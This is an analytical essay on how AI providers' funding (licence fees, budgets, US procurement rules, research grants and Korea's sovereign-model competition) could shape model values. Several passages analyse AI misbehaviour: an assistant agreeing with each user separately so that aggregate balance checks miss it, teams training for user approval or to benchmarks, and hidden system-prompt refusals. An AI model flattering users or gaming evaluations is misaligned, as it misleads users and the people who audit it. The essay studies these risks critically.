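The federal judges deliberately set a high bar for challenging the fee. They accepted that diversity and balance are goals a broadcaster can only approach, and they left it room to choose its programmes. Individuals can't withhold payment over particular faults. The Bavarian court now has to examine whether the output fails the test, and the federal judges gave no sign that they thought it did. If the Bavarian court finds a gross failure, the Constitutional Court will have to decide what happens to the fee.

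German law ties the fee loosely to what the broadcasters broadcast, through a threshold rather than a sliding scale. They gain nothing by being a little more balanced than last year, and one bad programme doesn't put the fee at risk.

### What a household fee might do to a model

Nobody has yet run an AI provider on a household fee, so its effects on a model can only be inferred. The main effect would probably be that intense users no longer bring in extra revenue. The provider would have no financial reason to keep a lonely or compulsive user talking, and good reason not to, because conversations cost money.

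Broadcasting to an extra viewer costs almost nothing, so the BBC can seek both a wide audience and long viewing hours. A fee-funded public assistant would cost more to run with every query, so its provider would want everyone to use it, but only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that 28 million households each pay £5 a year, which gives the provider £140 million, and that each query costs a tenth of a penny to answer. If the average household asks 1,000 questions a year, the answers cost £28 million. If it asks 10,000, they cost £280 million, twice the provider's income.

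A provider funded by a licence fee would also want as few households as possible to resent it. For most questions this pressure is healthy, since people resent an assistant that misreads a tax letter or invents a bus timetable. But on a divisive question, such as whether immigration lowers wages, a direct summary of the evidence may please many people slightly and infuriate a few. Only the furious ones will share a screenshot or sign a petition, so the provider might reasonably conclude that a vague answer is safer and train its model to give one.

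The strength of this pressure would depend on who can take the fee away. In Britain, the minister who sets the fee can face public anger within days. Under the German test, critics would have to show a gross failure across the whole service over a long period, so a few unpopular answers would pose no legal threat. I therefore expect a model with a German-style fee to be somewhat more willing to discuss divisive subjects than one with a British-style fee. The German states can still refuse an increase, so the difference may be modest.

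A household fee also gives every group a claim on the service, since speakers of a small language can point out that they pay like everyone else. That claim rests only on fairness, because there are too few speakers to affect the provider's income much, and under a universal levy they couldn't stop paying anyway. S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster, shows that a licence fee can support a small language when the state requires it to. I doubt that a model would serve Welsh or Romansh well unless its remit required it to, even if their speakers paid a fee.

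Under the German procedure, an AI provider would submit a training plan and its cost, and a commission would look for savings without commenting on the model's values. Yet some of the easiest savings would affect those values. For example, taking example answers from a commercial model is cheaper than writing instruction data by hand, but the provider's model would pick up the commercial model's habits. A commission could still choose the commercial answers for purely financial reasons. Delay would also hurt an AI provider more than a broadcaster. Apertus went from its first version to version 1.5 in about a year, so a provider that waited two years for a judgment could fall well behind.

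### One bulletin or a million answers

The comparison with broadcasting fails most seriously because an AI assistant can be acceptable to everyone by telling different people different things. The BBC sends the same bulletin to people who disagree with each other. If it flatters one side, the other side hears it, so the BBC has to find something that both can tolerate. An assistant can tell a supporter of a new tram line that the tram is a fine idea and tell an opponent next door that it is a waste of money, leaving both satisfied and willing to keep paying.

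A household fee might reduce flattery aimed at heavy users but still allow plenty of flattery in general. The easiest way for a model to be acceptable to a divided public may be to agree with each person separately. Whether a provider would allow this depends on its release tests and training data, but the fee alone wouldn't prevent it.

The German diversity test would not detect it either. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the tram, half of them in favour and half against, and the model agrees with every one of them. The service as a whole is perfectly balanced, with 500 answers on each side, but no individual has received a balanced answer. A court that looked only at the overall output would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, it would have to compare the answers that different people received to the same question. Researchers can do that by sending a model pairs of identical questions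 from users who reveal opposite opinions.

Private answers also make it harder for the public to object, because a person who receives a slanted answer may never learn that their neighbour received a different one. This weakens the pressure for balance that broadcasters face, but it may also weaken the pressure for caution, since most controversial answers would never become public.

### A model run by the BBC

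The most concrete recent suggestion for a BBC AI model came in May 2026 from David Reid, a professor at Liverpool Hope University. The university's *Liverpool Hope academic calls on incoming BBC Director General* (2026) describes his proposal, "Reith 2.0", named after the BBC's first director-general. Reid asked the BBC to explore a sovereign AI platform that would combine a language model with lessons on how AI works, draw on trusted archive and educational material, and protect users' privacy. He compares it with the BBC's Computer Literacy Project, which taught people about home computers in the 1980s.

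The announcement doesn't propose an AI licence fee or any other funding formula. If the BBC funded Reith 2.0 from its existing income, the service would compete with programmes for a shrinking budget. The Green Paper suggested giving the BBC a new public purpose in technology and innovation. The chair of the MPs' committee told Nandy that the BBC had, in effect, responded to such ideas by saying it liked them but needed the money.

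Reid suggests starting with an existing open-weight model instead of building one from scratch. This would be far cheaper but, as with SEA-LION, the choice of starting model might affect the model's answers more than the funding formula does.

The BBC would also have to decide who could use the assistant. If it were open to everyone, like the BBC's website, each extra user would add costs without bringing in another licence fee. The BBC would then judge it by its reach and by whether it helped people understand AI. If users needed a television licence, as they do for iPlayer, the assistant would give people a reason to keep paying. Its managers, like those of a subscription business, would want to know which households were about to cancel and what might persuade them to stay.

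## What happens when politicians set the budget?

An appropriation is money that a legislature grants from general taxation, usually for one or a few years. It gives politicians more direct power over a public service than a household fee does. In most countries, the government drafts the budget, and the legislature amends and votes on it. A broadcaster or AI lab that depends on appropriations therefore has to ask for money from politicians whose conduct it may need to describe.

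Each budget vote gives politicians a chance to punish the provider. Over ten years, an annual budget gives them ten chances and a five-year settlement gives them two. A minister who dislikes a programme waits six months on average for the next annual vote but two and a half years for the next five-year one, and may have left office by then. However, a longer settlement puts more money at stake in each vote. A 10% cut to a budget of £50 million a year costs the provider £5 million under an annual vote and £25 million under a five-year settlement. A long settlement should therefore still leave the provider under pressure, but concentrate it in the months before renewal.

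### The price of silence

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) uses a mathematical model to explain how a government can capture the press without censoring it. In the model, an incumbent politician may be bad, and news outlets sometimes find proof. The incumbent can privately offer each outlet cash or a favour to keep quiet, such as a regulation that helps another of the owner's businesses. In Peru, Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief kept records of his bribes, and he paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians.

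An outlet that refuses the money publishes the story and attracts an audience, which it shares with any other outlet that publishes. If all the others have accepted, the one that refuses has the story to itself and earns the full value of the audience, *a*. The incumbent therefore has to offer every outlet as much as it would earn as the only one with the story. Delivering the money may also be difficult, because laws forbid it or because the politician has to disguise it. Each unit that reaches an outlet costs the incumbent τ units, so silencing *n* outlets costs *n*τ*a*. The incumbent pays if this is no more than *r*, the value of staying in office:

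*n*τ*a* ≤ *r*.

Suppose *r* is 50, *a* is 10 and τ is 2, so silencing one outlet costs 20. An incumbent facing two outlets pays 40 and stays in office. Silencing three would cost 60, which is more than *r*, so the incumbent pays none of them and all three publish. Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media, unless their governance protects them, as they think the BBC's does. If τ fell to 0.5, the same incumbent could silence ten outlets.

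Politicians who vote on a budget usually exert influence by threatening to cut it, which requires no extra spending if the threat works. Suppose a broadcaster receives a grant of 100 a year and believes a critical story would raise its chance of losing the whole grant by five percentage points. The expected loss is 5. If the story would bring in only 2 in donations, a manager who cared only about money would drop it. Most editors care about other things too, so this is a worst case.

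In Besley and Prat's model, outlets with more to gain from their audience are more expensive to silence. Income from users may tempt an AI provider to flatter them, but it also helps the provider keep operating if a displeased minister cuts its budget.

The number of outlets matters for AI as well. A government gains little by silencing one public model if people can ask several commercial ones the same question. It gains more if the public model is the only good one in a small language, or the only one that schools and government offices may use.

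Besley and Prat compared their theory with data from 88 countries. Where the state owned at least 30% of the newspaper market, the chief executive had been in office for an average of 12.4 years, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Corruption was also higher, at 3.7 compared with 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 6. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and warn against interpreting it causally. Authoritarian leaders tend both to stay in office and to own newspapers, so the pattern could arise even if state ownership had no effect on voters.

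### The Corporation for Public Broadcasting

In 1967 the United States created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private non-profit organisation, as an arm's-length body for public broadcasting. Congress funded the CPB, which passed the money on to the television network PBS, the radio network NPR and local stations. Politicians decided the total and the president nominated the board, but officials weren't supposed to direct the programmes.

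The arrangement came under pressure within five years. In June 1972 President Nixon vetoed a bill to fund the CPB for two years. He publicly objected that the organisation was becoming too centralised, while his aides resented programmes they considered hostile. In the mid-1970s Congress began approving the money about two years in advance, so that an angry president or Congress couldn't immediately cut off a station's income.

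Congress still voted every year, though, and could take back money it had already approved. In July 2025 it did so at President Trump's request, cutting $1.07 billion meant for the CPB's next two fiscal years, according to Poynter (2025). The vote was largely along party lines, and the cut was part of a $9 billion package that also reduced foreign aid. Michigan Public's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting says it's shutting down* (2025) reports that a Senate committee then declined to restore any of the money for the following year.

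Trump objected to the content of public broadcasting. Fortune (2025) reports that he had long accused public broadcasters of extreme liberal bias and called the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) a "monstrosity". He had also attacked this arm's-length body before it lost its budget, firing three of its board members in April 2025.

The CPB's board voted unanimously on 10 December 2025 to dissolve it rather than keep it dormant and unfunded, according to the Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026). The board feared that someone could misuse a dormant CPB for political ends, C21Media reports, and it apparently thought the CPB's trusted name added to that danger.

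The defunding of NPR and PBS is strong evidence that politicians will punish a public service for what they believe it broadcasts, and that advance funding doesn't stop them. It is weaker evidence that budget threats make journalists timid, because the government would have had less reason to defund NPR and PBS if decades of threats had made them obedient. Some stations may still have softened their coverage to avoid trouble, but we can't tell from the cut alone.

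### Should public money pay for journalism?

The cut revived an old American argument about whether the government should fund journalism at all. Vivian Schiller, a former head of NPR, thinks that "mixing journalism and federal funding is just a recipe for disaster". She would rather have communities and philanthropists support the rural stations that lost the most. In Current's *Why public funding still matters for journalism in a democracy*, Rodney Benson, a sociologist at New York University, replies that donations can't replace the lost money. He counts a reported $70 million increase in donations and a $37 million foundation initiative, together about a tenth of the $1.1 billion that Congress took back.

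The events of 2025 support Schiller's argument, since a broadcaster can't lose federal money it never depended on. Benson's own research also supports part of her case. His team analysed 3,450 articles from 51 news outlets in the United States, Sweden and France, and found that outlets funded mainly by philanthropy were especially likely to produce public-service news. The journalist Bill Moyers told Benson that he had to raise all the money for his PBS programmes but had far more freedom there than at the commercial network CBS.

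Benson's strongest point is that foundations and individual donors tend to support journalism for educated, affluent people. Before the cuts, Americans spent about $3 per person on public media, including state and local money, and 8% of them used NPR's website each week. Swedes spent about $83 per person, and 55% watched the public broadcaster SVT each week. Differences in history and competition explain some of that gap. Still, Benson found that public media in Sweden and France gave a mass audience more public-service information than commercial outlets did.

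Private donors can also create political trouble. Benson recalls that Schiller herself left NPR after one of its fundraisers made pandering remarks to a Republican operative posing as a donor.

The first year without federal money gives some support to both sides. *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (Folkenflik, 2026) describes both reinvention and anxiety. South Dakota Public Broadcasting laid off the presenter Lori Walsh and cancelled her public affairs show, then brought her back as a podcaster after listeners donated. Donations restored some of the lost service, but a station in a poor area with few listeners can't count on the same response.

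A public AI provider would face a similar choice between government funding and donations. A provider that relied on donors would be harder for a legislature to punish, but its developers would have reason to serve the people and causes that donors care about. Speakers of a neglected language, for example, would need a wealthy donor who cared about them.

### Threats, cuts and changed coverage

Governments can influence a broadcaster through its budget without abolishing it. In 2019 an Australian Senate committee criticised the government for using "funding as a lever to exert political influence" within the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), according to Freedom House's *Securing a Vibrant Future for the World's Public Broadcasters*. The governing coalition increased the ABC's funding in 2022 after years of cuts, and the Labor government that followed promised a five-year funding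 cycle. The senators were politicians themselves, so their criticism is better evidence of a dispute over the ABC's funding than of any change in its journalism.

A large budget does not show that a public broadcaster is independent, because money can also come with control. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary kept the public broadcasting group MTVA well funded, but *Pressure on Public Media*, Chauvel's report for Reporters Without Borders, found that it lacked independence. The state regularly gave honours to MTVA's leaders and chief editors. In Besley and Prat's terms, MTVA resembles an outlet that has accepted payment.

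The case of Spain's public broadcaster, RTVE, is closer to evidence of changed coverage. Chauvel reports that Mariano Rajoy's government appointed RTVE's head and hired outside journalists who shared the government's views, and that RTVE then aired a glaringly narrow range of opinion. But the narrowness is Chauvel's judgement rather than a measurement, and the government acted through appointments, not the budget.

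Budget cuts change how much a broadcaster produces. The BBC World Service blamed a two-year freeze of the licence fee when it replaced Arabic and Persian radio with digital services. But producing less does not necessarily make a broadcaster more obedient to politicians. To detect softer coverage, a researcher would need a before-and-after comparison, as with the BBC and ITV News.

Sweden has unusually good information about the content of its public broadcasting. Some politicians there have called for cutting or abolishing the public broadcasters. In February 2020 the Sweden Democrats asked a parliamentary committee to summon the broadcasters' heads over two broadcasts, but the committee refused. Reportrar utan gränser's *Swedish Public Service Broadcasting Under Fire* cites studies of every election campaign since 1979, which found that public broadcasters favoured or disadvantaged parties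 less than other media did, and that different parties benefited in different years.

This suggests that the broadcasters were fairly even-handed despite the pressure. The studies covered election campaigns, not the months around a funding decision, so they don't rule out a temporary softening of coverage then. Sweden is also an easy test, because its broadcasters have less to fear from any one vote than the CPB had. Since 2019, it has paid for public media through an earmarked tax outside the annual budget.

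Counting critical stories wouldn't settle the matter either. Besley and Prat show that a country may have no scandals because independent journalists discourage politicians from misbehaving, or because captured journalists don't report the misbehavior. A researcher would need to start from events that courts or auditors had confirmed and check which outlets left them out. This is easier with an AI model, because the researcher can ask it about each event directly.

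### The American rule for AI that agencies buy

The clearest case of a government tying money to a model's values comes from the United States. On 23 July 2025, Trump issued *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that met two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids it to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The second principle also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

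The order responds to some real failures, including its example of an AI model that inaccurately changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in historical images. But its definition of DEI covers much more than inaccuracy, including the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an official asked why a department hired so few women, an answer that summarised research on unconscious bias could satisfy the first principle and fail the second. The order also gives only one political side's ideas as an example of dogma.

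Vendors can fairly easily meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A company could therefore respond to the principle without changing its model's answers.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. It repeats the two principles but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. For sensitive uses they can ask for more, including system prompts, content filters and the results of tests with paired political questions. The memo makes compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, and it expires in December 2027 unless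 the budget office extends it.

Agencies have since written different versions of the rule. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) sets out one of the stricter ones. By default, a contractor's model must not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". If the contractor fails to correct a serious breach in time, the department can withhold payment.

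The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, chose softer wording. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the agency dropped the ban on partisan judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles" after industry complaints. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to produce factual and objective answers. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. The June draft would have allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem.

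The Pentagon kept the original principles. Its contracting chief sent out adaptable contract templates on 20 October 2026 and stressed that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

| Rule | What it asks of the model | What the vendor risks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Losing eligibility, payment or the contract | Vought |
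| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No default preference for a party, ideology or viewpoint | Withheld payment, suspension or termination | Department of Energy |
| GSA clause, effective 19 October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers | Suspension at any time; removal costs up to 25% of the order after termination for cause | Will |
| Pentagon memo, 20 October 2026 | The original two principles, in adaptable wording | Depends on the contract | Harper |

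Much depends on who decides whether a model is neutral. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, a truthful answer disadvantages the viewpoint that they do. A literal reading of the Energy Department's clause would forbid that answer, although the same clause requires accuracy. Officials have to choose which requirement takes priority, and they work for one of the parties towards which the model is supposed to be neutral. The department can act only if it reasonably determines that the contractor has materially failed to comply, which gives a vendor grounds to object. GSA leaves itself more freedom, because it may also test for any "other factors determined by the Government".

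### Who the rule binds

The American rule binds vendors that sell AI to federal agencies, including any public AI provider that does so. It attaches no conditions to public providers' grants or appropriations, and a university that releases a model for free has no contract for an agency to enforce. Vought exempts models that agencies acquire under a free, open-source licence, though he tells agencies to check them against the principles before use.

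Vought expects federal agencies that build their own models to document their training, evaluation and handling of user feedback in a way that demonstrates the same principles, but lets them decide whether to apply his full requirements. The Energy Department has for now excluded its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories. It says the policy is hard to apply to basic and applied research and promises further guidance. Those laboratories are among the closest American equivalents to the supercomputing centres behind Apertus and ALIA, so that guidance could affect public AI more than anything in the current clause.

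The rule could put pressure on vendors without changing any model's answers. To find out whether it has changed them, someone would have to compare the versions that agencies use with the versions sold to everyone else, before and after the contracts changed. A large company could write a special system prompt for federal customers and leave its ordinary product as it was. But if maintaining two versions were too much trouble, the company could build the government's preferences into the product it sells to everyone.

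A similar condition in an appropriation would probably have more force, because a public provider that received 90% of its income from one ministry would have to comply or dismiss most of its staff, while a company that earned 2% of its revenue from federal agencies could refuse their terms and survive.

### One change and every answer

Politicians may find it easier to influence a model than a newsroom because far fewer people have to cooperate. Sweden's public television and radio companies had more than 4,000 permanent employees in total in 2019. A minister who wanted gentler coverage would need many editors and reporters to help, and any of them could refuse or tell a newspaper. In 2018, staff at Spain's public broadcaster RTVE protested against political interference by dressing in black on Fridays for months, and viewers could see them.

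One employee at an AI provider can add a sentence to the system prompt that makes the model decline questions about a minister's expenses. Unlike suppressing a news story, this doesn't require the cooperation of reporters, who might resign in protest. If the service answers a million questions a day and one in 500 concerns the government, that sentence could affect up to 2,000 answers a day, and each user would see only a polite refusal.

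A model's deeper tendencies are harder for politicians to change, because some come from its general text training, and retraining it to be kinder to the government may have unwanted side effects. Crude instructions also tend to get noticed, because users compare answers and share the strange ones. A ministry can pressure the operator it funds, but it can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

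Publishing the training record makes political pressure easier to detect. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that GSA counts a model as "fully open" only if the public can inspect its architecture, weights, code and training, validation and testing data. An outsider with all of this material could compare the instruction data for two versions of a model and find, for example, that 3,000 examples about the finance ministry were missing from the newer one. They could then train two small models, one with those examples and one without, to test whether removing them changes the answers.

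Old model weights are also useful evidence, because a researcher can ask the versions from before and after a budget vote the same 500 questions about the government. Researchers who study broadcasting can't compare coverage this way, because the news itself changes from month to month.

An open record doesn't include system prompts that operators add later or examples that a cautious team decided not to write. Even complete data may not reveal what a model will learn from it. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo learned to give in to users from conversations that never showed a model doing so.

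The American rules give information about a model's prompts and training mainly to the government, which pays for it. Agencies can ask for system prompts. Vendors must give the Energy Department advance notice of material changes to a model, and must tell GSA within seven days about changes that materially increase bias. None of these provisions requires vendors to tell the public. If a vendor changed how its model discussed the government, the government could know long before the model's users did.

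## What do research grants and national model competitions reward?

Most public AI providers rely on research grants and supercomputer time, which ministries and research agencies award for a fixed period and a stated purpose. Few have a yearly budget line that politicians could cut. A grant gives the provider good reason to deliver what its application promised and to look like a strong candidate for the next award, but it doesn't reward extra usage.

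What a state-backed project has to deliver varies between countries. Japan's National Institute of Informatics runs one called LLM-jp, with 149 staff, 60 of them research assistants. In a progress report to the education ministry, the institute's director, Kurohashi (2026), describes aims well beyond building a high-performing model. The project publishes its training data and methods so that others can study how language models work, and it trains researchers. By those aims, it could still succeed with a mediocre model if it kept excellent records.

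European grants have often rewarded developers for covering a particular language. Tan and colleagues list models such as NorMistral, Minerva and Poro, whose developers relied mainly on computing time from EuroHPC and national supercomputing bodies. The models work in their languages, but the grants split the available computing time among so many projects that none had enough to build a frontier model. European funders have since moved towards broadly multilingual models, and OpenEuroLLM is the largest current project of this kind.

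### South Korea's competition

South Korea's criteria are unusually explicit. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to build sovereign models. The ministry gave high marks at selection for in-house development and open-source policies, according to The Asia Business Daily, and planned to eliminate one team every six months. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) gives the target as at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The leading contestants are private companies, and count as public AI providers only because the state helps to pay for their models.

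The main prize is computing. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*, reports that support per team rose from the equivalent of about 500 Nvidia B200 chips in late 2025 to 768 in early 2026, with about 1,000 planned for the following half-year. Renting those 1,000 chips for six months costs about 40 billion won. ("Dokpamo" is the project's Korean nickname.)

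The first evaluation, in January 2026, gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for outside experts' judgement and 25 for ratings by AI professionals. DigitalToday reports that the ministry eliminated NC AI for its low score and Naver Cloud for failing a test of independence. NC AI's consortium included ETRI, which describes itself as the only government-funded research institute chosen for the project. The ministry then held an extra call for applicants and added a startup, Motif Technologies.

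In August 2026 it eliminated Motif. According to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026), the ministry at first withheld the scores because naming the leaders in the first round had boosted their reputations more than their scores justified and risked stigmatising the other teams. It released the scores in full after Motif asked and the other teams agreed. The table uses the figures from Kim's *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (2026).

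| Team | Global index (25) | Korean benchmark (15) | Experts (35) | AI startup heads (15) | Public (10) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

The scores matter only near the cut-off. SK Telecom scored 1.6 points more than LG but gets the same computing, while Motif scored 3.2 points less than LG and loses its place. Norway's publication formula changed how managers treated researchers even though little money depended on it. A Korean team that expects to finish near the cut-off has a much stronger reason to study the scoring than those managers had.

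### Where the points are

The evaluation company Artificial Analysis produces the global index, which covers coding, scientific reasoning and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job with many steps. Four points on the index are worth one point in the competition. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) points out that this conversion reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to about four.

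User ratings were worth much more. The 49 startup heads and 185 members of the public tried each model on a website built by its team and rated it from 1 to 5. Raising the average rating by one point in both groups would have added five points to a team's total. Motif averaged about 2.8 and 2.9 in the two groups, while its rivals averaged between 3.6 and 3.9. To catch LG, Motif could have raised its index score from 47.4 to about 60, or its average user rating by about two-thirds of a point.

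The second option looks easier. A team could achieve it through real improvements such as faster replies, better Korean or a clearer website, but also by making the model more agreeable. The panel's ratings aren't used to train the model, but a team could train it on ratings from similar people before the next round. That would bring back the risk of flattery found in the experiments on user feedback, even though the team isn't paid for usage. There is no evidence that any Korean team has done this.

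User approval as a whole determined which team lost its computing. Without the 25 points from both groups of users, Motif would have finished second with 51.7 points, and LG would have been eliminated with 50.1. *120 billion won of GPU support for three "national AI" teams* (Ahn, 2026) reports vice minister Ryu Je-myung's view that no single category was decisive, and he was right that the public panel alone didn't change the result.

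### How much safety counted

Safety made up a small part of the score in both rounds. In the first round, the Korean benchmark was worth 10 points and tested mathematics, knowledge, understanding of long texts, reliability and safety. The country's AI Safety Institute helped run the reliability and safety tests. In the second round, the benchmark was worth 15 points, and Kim lists eight areas for it, including reliability, safety and "social safety".

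If the eight areas had equal weight, those three would be worth 5.6 points out of 100. The real weights must be different, because Upstage had the highest raw total but SK Telecom had the highest converted score. Still, equal weights give a rough idea of the incentive. With them, a team would gain about 0.19 points by either raising its model's safety score by ten percentage points or raising its average user rating by 0.04.

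On the whole benchmark, the best and worst teams were only 0.7 points apart, compared with 4.1 on the global index and 5.0 on user ratings. A test on which every team does well can still serve as a minimum standard, but it gives teams little reason to improve further. The experts may also have awarded points for safety, since Han and Kim report that LG received credit for its system for ensuring reliability. Sycophancy and political balance do not appear in any of the published headings, although "social safety" might cover some kinds of bias.

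### Training for the test

Motif came first on the global index and last with every group of human judges. The experts and the public each ranked the four teams in exactly the reverse order of the index. Only Motif's result needs an explanation, because the three surviving teams scored within 0.4 points of each other with the experts and within 0.3 with the public. The full reversal is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the index no longer tracks quality.

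Some people suspected "benchmaxing", or training a model to suit a known test. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting (learning the test's particular questions instead of the general skill), so the complaint didn't affect the scores. Motif suspects that ordinary users preferred models from famous companies. The index also measures coding and agent tasks that the public may never try, and Motif, a small company, may have had fewer people to polish its website. The ministry could test whether users favoured famous companies by asking a new panel to rate the same models without knowing who made them.

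The finding by Artificial Analysis doesn't rule out a milder distortion. A team can spend six months on coding because it earns more points, and neglect other qualities, without its model memorising any questions. A search for memorised answers wouldn't detect this version of the multitask problem.

The ministry revises the criteria every six months in consultation with the teams, which makes it harder for them to spend years perfecting a model for one test. But because the teams help write the rules, they may be reluctant to propose tests on which they would all do badly, which might include a demanding test of candour.

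### The next round and the larger prize

*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the third evaluation should leave two finalists in February 2027. In early October the ministry was still discussing the criteria with the teams. A few days earlier, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had written that the aim should be models that people choose in practice rather than a few more benchmark points. *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon: Dokpamo continues* (Seo, 2026) reports his concern that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models. If the ministry scored adoption directly, the grant competition would begin to resemble a funding formula based on usage.

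The government is also planning a separate frontier programme from March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won of public investment. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 Nvidia chips and 800 billion won is for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Participating companies must match the public money with private funds, and the state will take equity in return for its investment instead of simply lending chips. According to Ahn's October interview, Ryu told reporters that the goal was to rival the best Chinese open models, since competing on equal terms with the richest American companies would be unrealistic.

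Equity could change the incentives. A ministry that lends chips for six months wants a good result at the next evaluation, while a shareholder also wants the company to be worth something in five years. The private investors will presumably want revenue, so a company that takes money from both public and private investors may face the pressures of a national competition and a commercial service at once.

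### A rule about where a model comes from

The competition's independence rule may be its most direct influence on values. A team can use open-source designs, but it must train its own weights from scratch. Naver Cloud broke this rule by using weights from a Chinese model for its vision encoder, the part that processes images, according to DigitalToday's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. The ministry wanted to ensure that no outside party could restrict or interfere with a national model. The "ethical" part of the check covered respect for licences and disclosure of sources, not how the model behaves.

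The rule also prevents a team's model from inheriting values from an existing base model, as SEA-LION may do. A Korean team has to choose its own general training text, so more of the model's early tendencies come from decisions made in Korea. Pretraining takes a lot of computing, which leaves the team less for instruction tuning and for testing how the finished model behaves.

However, a team could train a model from scratch and still give it a foreign model's habits by using the foreign model's answers for instruction tuning. The published minimum condition concerns weights, and it is unclear how the ministry would treat a model trained on such answers. An auditor who cared about values would need to check the source of both the weights and the tuning data.

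### What the money leaves out

Grants usually pay for building a model but not for maintaining it or serving its users. Tan and colleagues argue that public funding should cover both, along with data and the later stages of training, instead of concentrating on pretraining. They also warn that open models are often less safe than closed ones. Testing for harmful behaviour and monitoring for new problems require sustained investment, which volunteers and underfunded organisations can't reliably provide.

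*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open model projects and a review of earlier research on Hugging Face. The earlier research found that people work intensively with a new model and soon move to the next one. About 1% of the models account for 99% of downloads, and most maintenance aims to improve performance rather than fix faults. Many users ask for documentation and support, which take staff time and rarely produce a publishable result.

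This affects values because some faults appear only after release. Suppose a public model gives bad advice to people in debt. A benchmark may not include questions about debt, and by the time users complain, the grant may have ended and the researchers may have moved on to another model. The fault then remains, even though nobody intended it and everyone would like to fix it.

### When companies fill the gap

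A company may take over work that no grant pays for. llama.cpp is free software that lets people run open models on their own computers. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examined 7,681 accepted changes to its code. Individuals made about 65% of the changes in the earliest months but about 30% by 2026, as company staff and the core team did more of the work. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, whose business depends on remaining the main place to find open models.

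Lee and colleagues see this as a loss of control, since hardware makers and Hugging Face now influence which models and machines the software supports best. They call for sustained public funding of such tools. But llama.cpp might have decayed without the companies. Contributions from chipmakers helped it run on 17 types of hardware, which gives users more choice.

Public providers face the same dilemma with donated computing. A company that donates computing to a public alternative to its own products can weaken that alternative by withdrawing the donation, but many public bodies can't afford enough computing without such help. The project behind BLOOM, an early open model with more than 1,000 contributors, avoided some of this dependence by using a French public supercomputer at a subsidised rate, but it still needed someone else to decide that its training run deserved the time.

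Buying from a company creates less dependence than accepting gifts from it. Korea plans to spend 83% of its frontier budget on Nvidia chips, but if it owns them, it can keep using them after a quarrel with Nvidia. A provider running on donated cloud credits has to stay on good terms with the donor every year. Its staff might hesitate to publish a model that criticises the donor's products, though this is an inference from the incentive and no one has measured it.

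### Borrowed answers

Funding research with computing time also affects how a team teaches its model to behave. Suppose a team needs 10,000 example answers for instruction tuning. If a careful writer takes 20 minutes over each, the work takes about 3,300 hours, or two years for one person. The team can't pay a writer with supercomputer time, but it can use that time to run an open-weight model that produces 10,000 answers in less than a day. The machine-written answers cost almost nothing for a team with plenty of computing time and few staff.

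Legal restrictions have a similar effect. Tan and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to build competitors, and that companies tend to keep their users' feedback, so public labs can't easily obtain it. A public lab may therefore turn to open-weight models with looser licences, and its own model may pick up their habits, as OLMo 3 did with Qwen's.

Grants therefore seem to shape values mainly through what they leave underfunded. The Korean criteria and the Japanese and European projects specify languages, openness, independence or performance, but not which opinions a model should express. Korea's user ratings are a partial exception because they could reward agreeableness, though not a particular view. If nobody pays people to write and check example answers, the model's manner and many of its judgements will tend to come from whichever model supplied the examples.

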